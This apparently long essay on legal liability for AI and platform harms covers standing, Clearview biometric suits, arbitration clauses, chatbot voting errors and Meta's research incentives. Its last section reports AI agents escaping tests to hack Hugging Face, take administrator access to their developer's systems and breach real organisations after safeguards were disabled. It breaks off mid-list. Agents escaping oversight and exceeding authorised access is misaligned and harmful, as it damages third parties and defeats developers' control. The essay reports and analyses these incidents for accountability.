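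An earlier suit had not fixed the problem. TransUnion had confused Sandra Cortez with a suspected Colombian drug trafficker, and in 2010 an appeals court upheld her $150,000 award against the company. TransUnion was still matching on names alone when Ramirez went to buy his car.

Ramirez sued under the Fair Credit Reporting Act on behalf of a class of 8,185 people whom TransUnion had mislabeled, as Pierce Atwood's *Supreme Court Addresses Concrete Harm, Limits Standing in FCRA Class Action* explains. Both sides agreed that TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 of them to outside businesses during the seven months the case covered. Nobody had proved that any business saw the alerts on the other 6,332.

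The Act lets consumers collect between $100 and $1,000 for a willful violation without proving a loss. The jury awarded each class member almost the maximum, plus punitive damages. The Ninth Circuit then cut the punitive damages, reducing the total to the $40 million that Security Magazine reports.

| Stage | People | Per person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jury verdict, 2017 | 8,185 | $7,337 | $60.1m |
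| Ninth Circuit, 2020 | 8,185 | $4,921 | $40.3m |
| Same rate for those who still had standing, 2021 | 1,853 | $4,921 | $9.1m |

The last row follows from the Supreme Court's 5–4 decision in June 2021 that only the 1,853 had standing to claim damages for the inaccurate alerts. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that a plaintiff needs a harm similar to one courts have traditionally recognized. The nearest match was defamation, which requires that someone other than the victim receive the false statement. Kavanaugh compared an alert that stayed in TransUnion's files to an insulting letter that its writer leaves in a desk drawer.

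The class argued that TransUnion could have sent the other alerts at any time. Kavanaugh answered that a risk of harm may justify an injunction, but not damages if the harm never happens. TransUnion had also mailed consumers information about the alerts in a form that broke the Act's rules, and the Court held that this was not a concrete injury either, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). The case went back to the lower courts, and the parties settled in 2022.

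Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, joined by the Court's three liberals. He argued that courts had historically let people sue over a violation of their own legal rights even if it did them no further harm. Congress had given each consumer a right to reasonable care in keeping their file accurate, and TransUnion had violated it 8,185 times. Thomas also thought it was common sense that being labeled a possible terrorist is harmful.

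The majority worried that if people could sue without a real injury, private plaintiffs would be enforcing the law for the public while not answering to voters. That concern is fair, but the ruling weakens deterrence. TransUnion was equally careless with all 8,185 people, yet it had to pay only those whose reports a business happened to request during those seven months. An AI company that stores false risk scores on millions of people could likewise avoid damages in federal court for every score that nobody has used yet.

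The law firm Paul, Weiss says the decision limits Congress's ability to let private parties sue in federal court over violations of a statute. Thomas pointed out that state courts do not have to follow the federal rule on standing, so plaintiffs could bring some of these claims there instead.

### Clearview: a fixed sum for a face scan

Clearview AI has collected more than 60 billion images from social media, news websites and other public pages, according to the National Law Review. Its software measures the faces in them, so a police officer with a photograph of a stranger can find other pictures of the same person and often a name. Most people in the database don't know they are there, and few could show that being included had cost them money.

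The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a company to get a person's written consent before collecting a scan of their face. A victim can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, plus legal fees. The Illinois Supreme Court held in 2019 that a plaintiff does not have to prove any other injury.

The Illinois law's payments are not much larger than those in the credit reporting law. Its main advantage is that victims can use it in state court. In one suit against Clearview, the plaintiffs themselves argued that they had alleged no concrete injury, because they wanted a federal appeals court to send the case back to Illinois state court, which it did in 2021.

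The Illinois law has changed what Clearview does. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued under it, and in a 2022 settlement Clearview agreed to let Illinois residents opt out and accepted a permanent ban on giving private parties access to its database except in compliance with the law. Facebook agreed to pay $650 million over similar claims. It also shut down its face recognition system in 2021, although it cited public concern and unclear regulation as its reasons.

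Fixed sums can also be far too high. White Castle, a hamburger chain, estimated it might owe $17 billion for scanning its employees' fingerprints, because the Illinois Supreme Court held in 2023 that every scan was a separate violation. The legislature changed the law the next year so that each person can recover only once.

### Paying victims with a stake in Clearview

A class action against Clearview faced a different problem, which was that the company had little money. If a million Illinois residents were in the database, damages of $1,000 each would total $1 billion. Clearview was worth about $225 million in January 2024, and a retired judge who mediated the talks said it could not pay a judgment even in the tens of millions, according to Judge David Hamilton (2026) in *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation*.

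The lawyers therefore agreed to a payment equal to a 23% stake in Clearview, worth about $51.75 million at that valuation. The class would receive it if the company went public or was sold. Otherwise, a court-appointed official could sell the stake or demand 17% of Clearview's revenue since the settlement's approval. The deadline for that demand was September 30, 2027.

Each class member in Illinois would get ten shares of the money, each member in California, New York or Virginia would get five, and everybody else would get one. Suppose 100,000 people in Illinois, 200,000 in the other three states and 700,000 elsewhere filed claims. There would be 2.7 million shares worth about $19 each before legal fees, so a claimant in Illinois would get about $190 and one in Ohio about $19.

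Judge Sharon Johnson Coleman approved the deal on March 20, 2025 (Wainer, *Take It at Face Value*). Public Citizen, a consumer group representing two objectors, argued that the deal forced people to endorse the activity they had sued over and might pay them nothing. The attorneys general of 24 states and the District of Columbia supported the objectors (Biometric Update, *No end in sight for Clearview's US biometric data privacy lawsuits*). The states objected that the deal did not stop Clearview from using class members' faces, and they wanted at least a way for everyone in the country to opt out (Bloomberg Law, *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States*, 2025).

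*Injury Equity* (Schaack 2025) describes such settlements as a way to recover something from companies that in practice could not pay a judgment. Clearview would otherwise probably have gone bankrupt, and the class might have received nothing. Giving up a 23% stake is also a financial loss for the founders, which may deter others. But the stake means that victims gain when Clearview sells more searches, and its value depends on how well the company does rather than how many faces it scanned.

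On July 13, 2026, the Seventh Circuit threw out the approval. Hamilton, writing for the court, accepted both the stake and the lack of an injunction, but objected that nobody had negotiated for the people who would get only one share. All eight original class representatives had refused to agree to the settlement, and the lead lawyers had replaced them with four others, all of whom stood to get five or ten shares. The case is back before the trial court in Chicago, and there was no sign of a new settlement by early December.

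### Arbitration clauses and class action waivers

People can also lose the ability to sue as a group by agreeing to a company's terms. Those terms may include an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, and a class action waiver, which requires each customer to bring a claim alone. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the Supreme Court enforced such terms against a couple who had sued over a $30.22 charge on a phone advertised as free, even though California law would have let the class action proceed.

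Suppose a chatbot company wrongly takes $30 from each of a million users. Each user has a 60% chance of winning in small claims court. Filing costs $50, which the user gets back if they win, and the case takes four hours of the user's time, which they value at $20 an hour.

- **One user:** the expected recovery is 60% of $80, or $48. The cost is $130, so suing loses $82 on average. Even a user who was certain to win would lose $50.
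- **A class:** the expected recovery is 60% of $30 million, or $18 million. Lawyers who take a quarter can expect $4.5 million, enough to justify spending $2 million on the case.
- **The company:** if it could have prevented the loss for $5 million, the threat of a class action makes that worthwhile. If only 1,000 users sue alone, it expects to pay $48,000 and does nothing.

A fixed payment of $1,000 would raise the user's expected recovery in the first calculation to $630, about $500 more than the cost of suing.

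The main chatbot companies differ on whether users must arbitrate disputes. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), ChatGPT users agree to arbitration and give up class actions. They can opt out of arbitration within 30 days of opening an account and can still go to small claims court. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) contain neither an arbitration clause nor a class waiver, and send disputes over Claude to courts in San Francisco. Google's terms have also sent disputes to courts in Santa Clara County, according to a clause that ConductAtlas quotes. Microsoft has long required American consumers to arbitrate.

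OpenAI and Anthropic also limit their liability, as far as the law allows, to $100 or the user's recent fees, whichever is greater. OpenAI counts fees from the previous 12 months, and Anthropic from the previous six.

Two suits filed in 2026 show why the difference matters. In June, subscribers to Anthropic's Claude Max plans filed a proposed class action claiming that they got far less usage than the company had advertised (Konnath, 2026, *Anthropic Lied About Pricier Plans, Claude Max Users Say*). In May, a ChatGPT user filed a proposed class action accusing OpenAI of letting outsiders collect people's searches. California privacy law allows $5,000 per violation, and the plaintiff estimates that the class has millions of members, so the claim could be worth billions. But the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit points out that OpenAI's terms include a class waiver. If a judge enforces the waiver,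 users would have to bring their $5,000 claims separately.

Defenders of arbitration say it is quicker and cheaper than court, and that lawyers take much of the money in class actions. These arguments have some merit for a customer with a $5,000 claim, but not for someone who lost $30, because even a quick arbitration takes more time than the money is worth.

Plaintiffs' lawyers have responded by filing thousands of arbitrations at once, since companies usually pay most of the fees. At $2,000 each, 10,000 cases would cost a company $20 million before any hearing. Amazon dropped its arbitration clause in 2021 after customers filed about 75,000 claims. OpenAI has limited this tactic by grouping similar cases into batches of up to 50, with one set of fees per batch. In the example above, that would reduce the $20 million to $400,000.

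Congress could restrict these waivers. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule restricting them for financial products in 2017, but Congress overturned it within months.

### Wrong answers about how to vote

On November 2, 2026, the day before the midterm elections, NPR's Katie McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong. The figures came from the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026), by the nonprofit's founder, describes how researchers put common questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions to seven chatbots and AI search tools. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have led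 a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to one in three voting questions, Copilot to one in four and ChatGPT to one in ten. For one Michigan district, Claude gave registration deadlines that were later than the real ones. Anthropic replied that some safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers partly used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it had compared those answers with ones from Claude's web version and found similar results.

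Nobody has measured how many people lost a vote. Suppose ten million people asked such a question and 5.9% got an answer that could mislead them. If 1% of those 590,000 people then failed to vote, 5,900 votes would be lost, or about 14 per congressional district. The true number could be much lower, because the 5.9% average isn't weighted by how many people use each chatbot, and ChatGPT did better than Claude or Copilot.

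The strongest plaintiff would be someone who missed a registration deadline and had saved the chat. She would have to show that she was eligible, had relied on the chatbot and would otherwise have registered in time. A lost vote is probably concrete enough for standing, whereas a wrong answer she ignored would not be. But negligence law mostly covers injuries to people and property, and a claim over careless information usually requires a financial loss. She also could not rely on the constitutional right to vote in a suit against a software company, because that right protects her only against the government.

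Courts have been reluctant to hold publishers responsible for factual mistakes, even when people were badly hurt. In 1991, a federal appeals court rejected a suit by two mushroom hunters who needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia. A chatbot company can't blame an outside author as easily, but its terms warn users not to rely on the answers, and it would argue that the First Amendment protects speech about elections.

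Other possible plaintiffs have weaker cases:

- **A losing candidate** would have to show that the errors changed the result. Wrong deadlines affect both parties' supporters, so the net effect on the margin would probably be even smaller than the 14 votes in the example.
- **A civic group** could claim what it spent on correcting the errors, much as school districts claim counseling costs from social media companies. But the Supreme Court held in 2024 that an organization cannot gain standing merely by spending money to counter something it opposes.
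- **A paying subscriber** could say the product was worse than advertised, but the loss might be one $20 monthly fee.

A class of misled voters would also struggle to win certification, because its members asked different questions and relied on the answers to different degrees.

### What public enforcers can do

State attorneys general can often sue over deceptive business practices without proving harm to any particular person, as New Mexico did in its case against Meta. Users' arbitration agreements do not bind attorneys general. In 2024, Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, a company whose AI summarizes hospital records, over its claims about how rarely the product made errors. A similar case over voting information would need a comparable claim about accuracy, but OpenAI and Anthropic both warn users that answers may be wrong.

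Federal regulators have been more interested in political bias than in wrong voting information. In 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed treating the steering of chatbots toward "undisclosed ideological objectives" as possible consumer fraud, according to The New Republic. Giving voters an outdated voting deadline involves no hidden objective. Intent also matters under many election laws, so deliberate deception is easier to punish. The Federal Communications Commission fined a consultant $6 million over 2024 robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice and discouraged people from voting in New Hampshire's primary, but the legal basis for the fine was the calls' false caller ID.

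Election officials have had some success without suing anyone. In August 2024, five secretaries of state complained to Elon Musk that the chatbot Grok had given false ballot deadlines. Within weeks, Grok began directing users with election questions to the government website Vote.gov. This fix is simple and works even if the model is out of date, but officials depended on the company to cooperate.

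A rule could require such referrals, but it should not encourage chatbots to refuse every voting question. Gardner found that 32% of Spanish-language voting questions produced a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. An article in Tech Policy Press suggests requiring companies to adopt election policies, which independent auditors could then check. Auditors could also ask the chatbots each state's basic voting questions a month before registration closes. Companies could then correct the errors while people still had time to register, whereas a court ruling after the election would come too late.

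## Meta's internal research: does fear of lawsuits discourage looking for harm?

Anyone can check a chatbot's answers about registration deadlines, but it is much harder to find out what Instagram does to teenagers without help from Meta, which has the usage records and can survey millions of users. People with slow or hidden injuries therefore often depend on research by the company they want to sue. The threat of a lawsuit gives that company a reason to find and fix problems early, but also a reason not to look, because the results could help plaintiffs.

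The suits against Meta have produced unusually detailed evidence on this question. Some of it shows lawyers trying to limit research because of legal risk. But the best-known episode, the end of a study called Project Mercury, seems to have had more to do with bad press.

### Project Mercury

In November 2025, school districts that were suing Meta and other platforms filed a brief quoting internal documents obtained in discovery. According to the brief, *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), Meta's researchers designed the Mercury study in late 2019. With help from the survey firm Nielsen, they planned to ask a randomly chosen group to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month and to compare them with people who kept using the platforms as usual.

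In pilot tests, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta then halted the project, saying the "existing media narrative around the company" had biased the participants' answers. Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global affairs, questioned whether media coverage could explain the whole effect. Another employee worried that Meta would look like the tobacco companies if it kept bad results to itself and they leaked.

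According to Carrier Management, Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the company stopped the study because its method was flawed. CNBC's *Meta halted internal research suggesting social media harm, court filing alleges* (2025) quotes him as saying the study found only that people who believed Facebook was bad for them felt better when they stopped using it. In a separate post, he wrote that such a result "doesn't show anything about the actual effect of using the platform".

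Expectations are a weakness of such studies because, unlike patients in a blinded drug trial, participants know whether they have quit Facebook. The experiment that Allcott and colleagues ran with Meta before the 2020 election reduced this problem by having the comparison group quit too, for one week instead of six, so everyone knew they were in a study about quitting. The people who stayed off longer still felt slightly better. Mercury's result was therefore probably in the right direction, but the districts' account of it doesn't give the size of the effect.

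The election experiment also weakens the argument that Meta simply feared what research would find. It involved more than 35,000 users, and Meta had agreed that it could not block publication. But the study was mainly about politics, and its questions about mood were secondary.

The plaintiffs chose which passages to quote, and Meta called the quotations cherry-picked. The underlying documents were not public when the brief came out. The districts also accuse Meta of lying to Congress. In December 2020, senators asked whether Facebook could determine if greater use among teenage girls was correlated with signs of depression or anxiety, and the company answered no. Mercury doesn't prove that answer false, because the quoted result was not specifically about teenage girls. A 2017 document that listed increased anxiety among the "known negative effects" of social media on teenagers is harder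 to reconcile with the answer.

None of the quoted passages gives fear of lawsuits as a reason for ending Mercury. The large federal proceeding over social media addiction did not begin until October 2022, and the employee who mentioned tobacco was worried about a leak. Mark Zuckerberg also wrote an email amid bad press in September 2021, after the *Wall Street Journal* reported on Meta's research into Instagram and teenage girls. He suggested that Meta do less research of this kind and remarked that Apple did not seem to study such things, according to 9to5Mac's *Zuckerberg on why Meta should do less safety research*. Managers then discussed options including disbanding some research teams, but favored centralizing access to sensitive studies, according to Particle News' *Unsealed Emails Show Zuckerberg Considered Scaling Back Meta's Social-Issue Research*.

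### The virtual reality researchers

Six current and former employees have described a more direct role for lawyers. They alleged that after Congress began scrutinizing Meta in 2021, its lawyers screened, edited and sometimes vetoed research on the safety of its virtual reality products to "establish plausible deniability", according to AFP's *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025).

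Two of the six, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified before a Senate subcommittee on September 9, 2025. Savage had led research on young people's safety in virtual reality. She said Meta had told her not to study what kinds of harm children were experiencing, and Sattizahn recalled an order to erase evidence about the solicitation of children in Germany, according to WCPO's *Whistleblowers say Meta hid harms to children on its virtual reality platforms*. In written answers to the senators, Sattizahn (2025) said lawyers had often told him he couldn't do whole studies because it would be "risky" for Meta to have the data.

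A Meta spokesperson called the examples cherry-picked, according to TechYes' *Meta whistleblowers hearing virtual reality*.

The witnesses worked on this research, so their testimony about it is firsthand. But the claim about motive rests largely on their accounts of what the lawyers told them, and some of the restrictions could have had other reasons. In a letter from Senator Blackburn's office, senators quoted guidance that barred researchers from asking teenagers questions that might lead them to discuss dieting or body image. A company might impose that rule because it feared the answers, but an ethics board might also impose it to avoid upsetting vulnerable children.

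### What Meta's lawyers advised

The best evidence of a legal motive is four documents from a suit by the District of Columbia's attorney general. In these documents, from late 2022 and 2023, Meta's researchers discussed advice from the company's lawyers. Judge Yvonne Williams read them privately and described them in the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*. According to two of them, the lawyers advised researchers to remove findings that showed Meta knew about teenagers' developmental vulnerability, because government investigators could use those findings. A third concerned the lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on teenagers' mental health because of the litigation risk.

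Legal advice is normally confidential. In October 2025, Williams ordered Meta to hand over the documents under the crime-fraud exception, which applies when a client uses a lawyer's advice to further a crime, a fraud or similar misconduct. She found probable cause to believe that Meta had acted on the advice, but did not decide whether it had. Meta said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

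In January 2026, two California courts refused to apply the exception to the same documents. The federal court found that Meta still had the versions from before and after the advice, as U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026) notes in support of Meta. In July, the District's highest court declined to overturn Williams's orders, according to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026). The courts disagreed about whether the advice was confidential, which doesn't cast doubt on whether the lawyers gave it.

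The business groups say lawyers routinely give this sort of advice, and cite a guide for company lawyers called "Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell". Much of the advice they describe is harmless, such as telling employees not to present a guess as the company's conclusion. But if lawyers at other companies also routinely discourage unwelcome research, the problem goes well beyond Meta.

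Confidentiality also makes the motive hard to prove. The California state court held that plaintiffs may comment on what Meta studied and what it left unpublished, but may not see the legal advice that could explain those choices. Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a federal magistrate judge ordered Meta to produce the original version of a slide deck but let it withhold the messages in which lawyers urged changes. Jurors may therefore learn how the deck changed but not why the lawyers wanted the changes.

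Meta kept studying harm once it was in court. According to the districts' brief, it surveyed more than 1,000 mental health clinicians in 2022, and in 2023, after senior leaders resolved a "legal escalation", it began following 4,000 American teenagers through a school year. The districts say Meta never disclosed the results of the teenage study. One employee preferred not to give that study a cute acronym because one would make it sound more interesting "when/if it leaks". Outside virtual reality, legal pressure seems to have affected what Meta wrote down and published more than whether it did research.

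### When ignorance is cheaper

Without lawsuits, the public would probably never have heard of Mercury. The study came out in discovery, much as Tesla's recording came out through the plaintiffs' search for the crash data. The Markup's *We're basically pushers* (2026) describes other embarrassing conversations inside the companies that the social media suits have exposed.

Negligence law gives plaintiffs a reason to look for this evidence, because they have to prove that the company was careless. Under strict liability, they could win without finding out what its staff knew. Ramakrishnan agrees that this is an advantage of negligence, but he thinks the prospect of punitive damages would make many plaintiffs investigate anyway. He also cites research suggesting that reputational damage from a lawsuit deters a company more than the money it loses.

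The same evidence can make research expensive for the company. Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that its app is harmful. If so, the app has already done $100 million of harm and will do another $100 million unless it is fixed. A study would settle the question and let the company prevent the future harm, but it would also help people who were already hurt prove their cases. For simplicity, the study and the fix cost nothing.

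| | No study | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm to users | $100m | $50m |
| Share of the harm that victims can recover | 10% | 60% |
| Company expects to pay | $10m | $30m |

The study would prevent $50 million of expected harm but cost the company $20 million in extra damages, so the company has a financial reason not to do it. If victims could prove all their losses without the study, doing it would reduce the company's expected damages from $100 million to $50 million, and the company would have a financial reason to do it. Liability therefore discourages research most when the cause of an injury is hard to prove without that research, as it was in K.G.M.'s case.

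Ignorance is not a complete defense, since the K.G.M. jurors could find a failure to warn if Meta should have known of the danger, even if it didn't. But punitive damages usually require proof that a company consciously disregarded a risk, and internal studies are some of the best evidence of that.

### Is the problem worse for AI?

Ramakrishnan thinks the incentive to stay ignorant of harm is a bigger problem in frontier AI than in other industries. Agencies can demand tests or information from makers of cars, chemicals and consumer products, which partly offsets that incentive. Frontier AI developers face much weaker requirements, yet society relies on them to discover most of the risks, because they build the models and understand them best. He concludes that liability on its own is "in certain respects perverse" as a way to govern these developers.

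His argument also applies to how a company releases a model. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can log how people use it. If the developer instead publishes the model's weights, the files that let others run it themselves, victims of a cyberattack may never be able to show which model the attacker used. The company may then face less liability for the riskier kind of release. Strict liability would not solve this, since victims would still have to prove causation.

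AI developers nevertheless publish a good deal about the dangers of their models, for several reasons that fit with self-interest:

- **A published test can be a defense.** In its answer to the Raine family's suit, OpenAI said that GPT-4o had passed "thorough testing", as shown by its public safety scorecard.
- **Some dangers are also selling points.** Anthropic announced in 2026 that one of its models had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities. That worries security experts, but it also shows customers how capable the model is.
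- **Some disclosure is mandatory.** California requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and New York will soon have its own disclosure law.

Most safety reports are also of limited use to an injured person, because they describe what a model did in a laboratory, whereas a study like Mercury measures what a product does to the people who use it. OpenAI has published some research closer to Mercury, including a four-week trial with the MIT Media Lab, reported in March 2025, in which about 1,000 people used ChatGPT. Those who used it most tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, although the researchers had not randomly assigned how much people used it.

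That study came out five months before the Raines sued, so it doesn't show how OpenAI behaves when families are seeking damages. Published reports also don't show which studies a company decided not to run. The evidence from AI developers therefore weakens the claim that liability keeps them silent, but not the narrower worry that they avoid research on injuries to their own users.

### Three ways to make companies look

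The law could impose extra damages on companies that fail to investigate or disclose a danger. In 1997, the law professor Margaret Berger proposed letting people exposed to toxic substances recover damages from a company that had not properly researched the risks, without proving that the substance can cause their illness. Courts could also take the smaller step of relaxing the requirement to prove causation, which Ramakrishnan notes they already do for some plaintiffs who have strong evidence of negligence.

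In the example above, damages against a company that skipped the study would have to more than triple before running it became cheaper. Years later, and knowing what went wrong, a jury would also have to decide which studies a reasonable company would have run. Companies could respond by running the wrong kind of test, as the Raines say OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Penalties for hiding a result are easier to apply because there is a document to find, but they also give companies more reason never to create one.

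Independent researchers would take some of these decisions away from the company. In the 2020 election experiment, outside academics whom Meta did not pay had the final say over the analysis and the text. But Meta had to agree to the project, and the results on mood did not appear until April 2025. Senator Chris Coons, whose office published *Senator Coons calls for passage of transparency and accountability laws* (2025) after the hearing, has sponsored a bill that would require platforms to share data with approved researchers. An auditor needs similar powers. The auditor in Meta's settlement with the states will check whether Meta follows the agreed rules, which is different from looking for harms that nobody has yet identified.

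Mandatory reporting works well for events that are hard to miss, such as the car crashes companies must report to NHTSA. For slower harms it can backfire, because it gives companies another reason not to study them. The law would also have to require the research, as the Environmental Protection Agency can do for some chemicals. Ramakrishnan similarly wants to give government bodies or neutral experts the power to ensure that AI developers investigate risks properly.

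A testing requirement would remove most of the advantage companies gain by not looking for harm, and injured people could still use the results in court. But a regulator would have to know which harms to ask about, and it might not have thought of autoplay in 2012. Employees will often notice a problem first, so the requirement would work better if it also protected researchers who report that their company has refused to study one.

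## Catastrophic harm: escaped AI agents and damages no developer could pay

AI agents are systems that carry out multi-step tasks without a person directing each step. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests (Sinkewicz, *Anthropic says AI models accessed systems of 3 real organizations during testing*, 2026).

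Neither episode is known to have physically hurt anyone. The victims of such an escape may have no good legal claim, because the model was never on sale and the losses are mainly financial. If an escaped agent did far more damage, its developer could not pay for it.

### Eighty losses of control

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack on Hugging Face that lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents running on experimental models. OpenAI says it found out only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

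Other agents took data from Australian government websites, according to Stanciuc's *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (2026). Some gained administrator access to OpenAI's systems, including the one that stores its passwords. OpenAI has warned dozens of other organizations that its agents entered their systems, and some of those agents accessed employees' names, birth dates and addresses.

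Much of the complaint is still unproven, including the claim that OpenAI's culture puts growth ahead of safety. But the state says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That admission would make it hard for the company to argue that another escape was unforeseeable.

Lawyers had anticipated this kind of case in May 2024, when van der Merwe and colleagues imagined a model writing a computer worm during a test. The worm escapes, spreads to millions of machines and causes significant property damage. They thought the developer could plausibly be liable under existing law for failing to take reasonable precautions.

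### Who went to court

Hugging Face had the most obvious claim, but its chief executive, Clément Delangue, chose not to sue. He wanted $100 million in computing power and complete records of what the agents had done, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). OpenAI had agreed to neither as of July 27, Constantin reports in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (2026). By early December, there was no sign that Hugging Face or the three organizations in Anthropic's disclosure had sued.

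Hugging Face may have expected to get more by bargaining than by suing. In court it would have to prove its losses, and investigating and repairing a break-in could cost much less than $100 million. Discovery might have produced the records it wanted, but a private deal might have done so too, and could keep those records from everyone else.

The first suit came from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit that had not itself been hacked. It sued OpenAI in San Francisco on September 29 under California's Unfair Competition Law, seeking an injunction against further unauthorized access. LASST says it was injured because it had to divert work and resources to respond to the incident, according to Lotz (2026) in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit."

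A federal court would probably reject that injury, just as it would reject a civic group's spending on correcting chatbots' voting errors. But California's highest court held in 2023 that an organization can sue under the state's Unfair Competition Law if it spends resources responding to a business practice that threatens its mission. Private plaintiffs can't recover damages under that law, however, so a victory would cost OpenAI little unless it led to an injunction.

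LASST also has to address what OpenAI knew. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST relies on California's computer crime statute, which covers a person who "knowingly and without permission" accesses someone else's system. LASST alleges that OpenAI's staff knew or were willfully blind, because they had turned off the agents' safeguards against hacking and assigned tasks the agents couldn't solve as intended.

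A California law that took effect on January 1, 2026, prevents a defendant from arguing that its AI "autonomously caused the harm." It helps plaintiffs counter the argument that the agents, not OpenAI, did the hacking. But it doesn't prove that anyone at the company knew what the agents were doing, and defendants can still raise other defenses, including arguments about causation and foreseeability.

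The state has a stronger position. It accuses OpenAI of misleading people about how safely it tested its models and of creating a public nuisance, which is an interference with a right that the public shares. Bonta doesn't need to show that the state lost anything. He wants an injunction, OpenAI's profits from the alleged misconduct, and fines of $2,500 per violation. The fines would total $200,000 if each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, but could reach $2.5 billion if a court counted a violation for each of a million misled customers.

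The suit may also reveal more facts. Bonta had subpoenaed OpenAI in September and says he received mostly public information, blog posts and redacted documents. In discovery, a judge can order the company to hand over more.

OpenAI answers that the suit singles it out over a problem every major lab faces. That is a weak defense on the facts, since a whole industry can be careless, but a better argument about the remedy, because an injunction against OpenAI wouldn't bind Anthropic or Google. Florida's attorney general went further than Bonta in September and asked a court to pause OpenAI's development of its technology.

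### Unreleased models and financial losses

Product liability covers products that a company sells or otherwise puts on the market, so it may not cover an experimental model on its developer's own computers, even if courts agree that ChatGPT is a product. Ramakrishnan counts internal deployment among the gaps in product liability. This gap matters because developers usually haven't released their most capable models. California describes the models OpenAI is working on as "drastically more advanced" than those on the market.

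Negligence law has no such limit, since a developer must take reasonable care when it tests a model as well as when it sells one. But negligence law generally does not compensate people for purely financial losses, meaning losses that don't come from an injury to them or damage to their property.

California's Supreme Court applied this rule in 2019 to a gas leak near Los Angeles. The leak lasted for months and drove thousands of people from their homes, and local businesses lost their customers. The court held that the businesses couldn't recover their lost income through negligence claims, because the leak hadn't damaged their property.

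An escaped agent could easily cause the same sort of loss. If it knocked a web hosting company offline for two days and 10,000 online shops each lost $5,000 in sales, the shops would lose $50 million in total, but most would probably have no negligence claim against the developer.

The hosting company would have a better argument, especially if the agent had deleted or altered the company's data, although courts disagree about whether data counts as property. To sue for trespass to its computers, the company would also have to show real interference with them. In 2003, California's Supreme Court ruled against Intel, which had sued a former employee for sending mass emails to its staff, because the messages had neither damaged Intel's computers nor impaired their functioning. Computer crime statutes let the owner of a hacked system sue over the cost of responding, but they generally require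 proof of knowledge or intent.

Ramakrishnan wants courts to allow negligence claims for financial injury when a model acts much like a person committing a serious wrong. Hacking would clearly qualify, but a poor investment tip would not. This would close most of the gap for a company like Hugging Face. The online shops are a harder case, because letting them all sue would create the open-ended liability that judges wanted to avoid after the gas leak. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges sometimes limit a company's liability for large-scale harm because they consider "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability unfair.

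Anthropic, itself an AI developer, has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question, according to *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026).

### The European Commission's inquiry

The European Commission could act without waiting for a victim to sue. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or January, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). The Commission had asked both companies for information in October, partly to learn whether the breaches had affected organizations in the EU. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was still assessing the replies.

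Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales for breaking rules on transparency and risk reduction. But the Act exempts research, and both companies' agents escaped during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Constantin reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) that lawyers had already disputed the Act's reach in October.

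So the Commission may face a similar problem to a plaintiff with a product liability claim. Both rely on rules designed mainly for products on the market, but the accident happened before there was a product to sell.

### A $200 billion harm and a $5 billion company

Even if every gap in the law were closed, a developer could still be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages it owes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes this as a form of moral hazard, because such a company can lose only what it has. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, but the point is standard economics.

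Ramakrishnan uses an example in which a developer worth $5 billion has a model with a 2% chance of causing $200 billion of harm. It can choose among three safety regimes:

- A $10 million regime would cut the risk to 1%.
- A $50 million regime would cut it to 0.5%.
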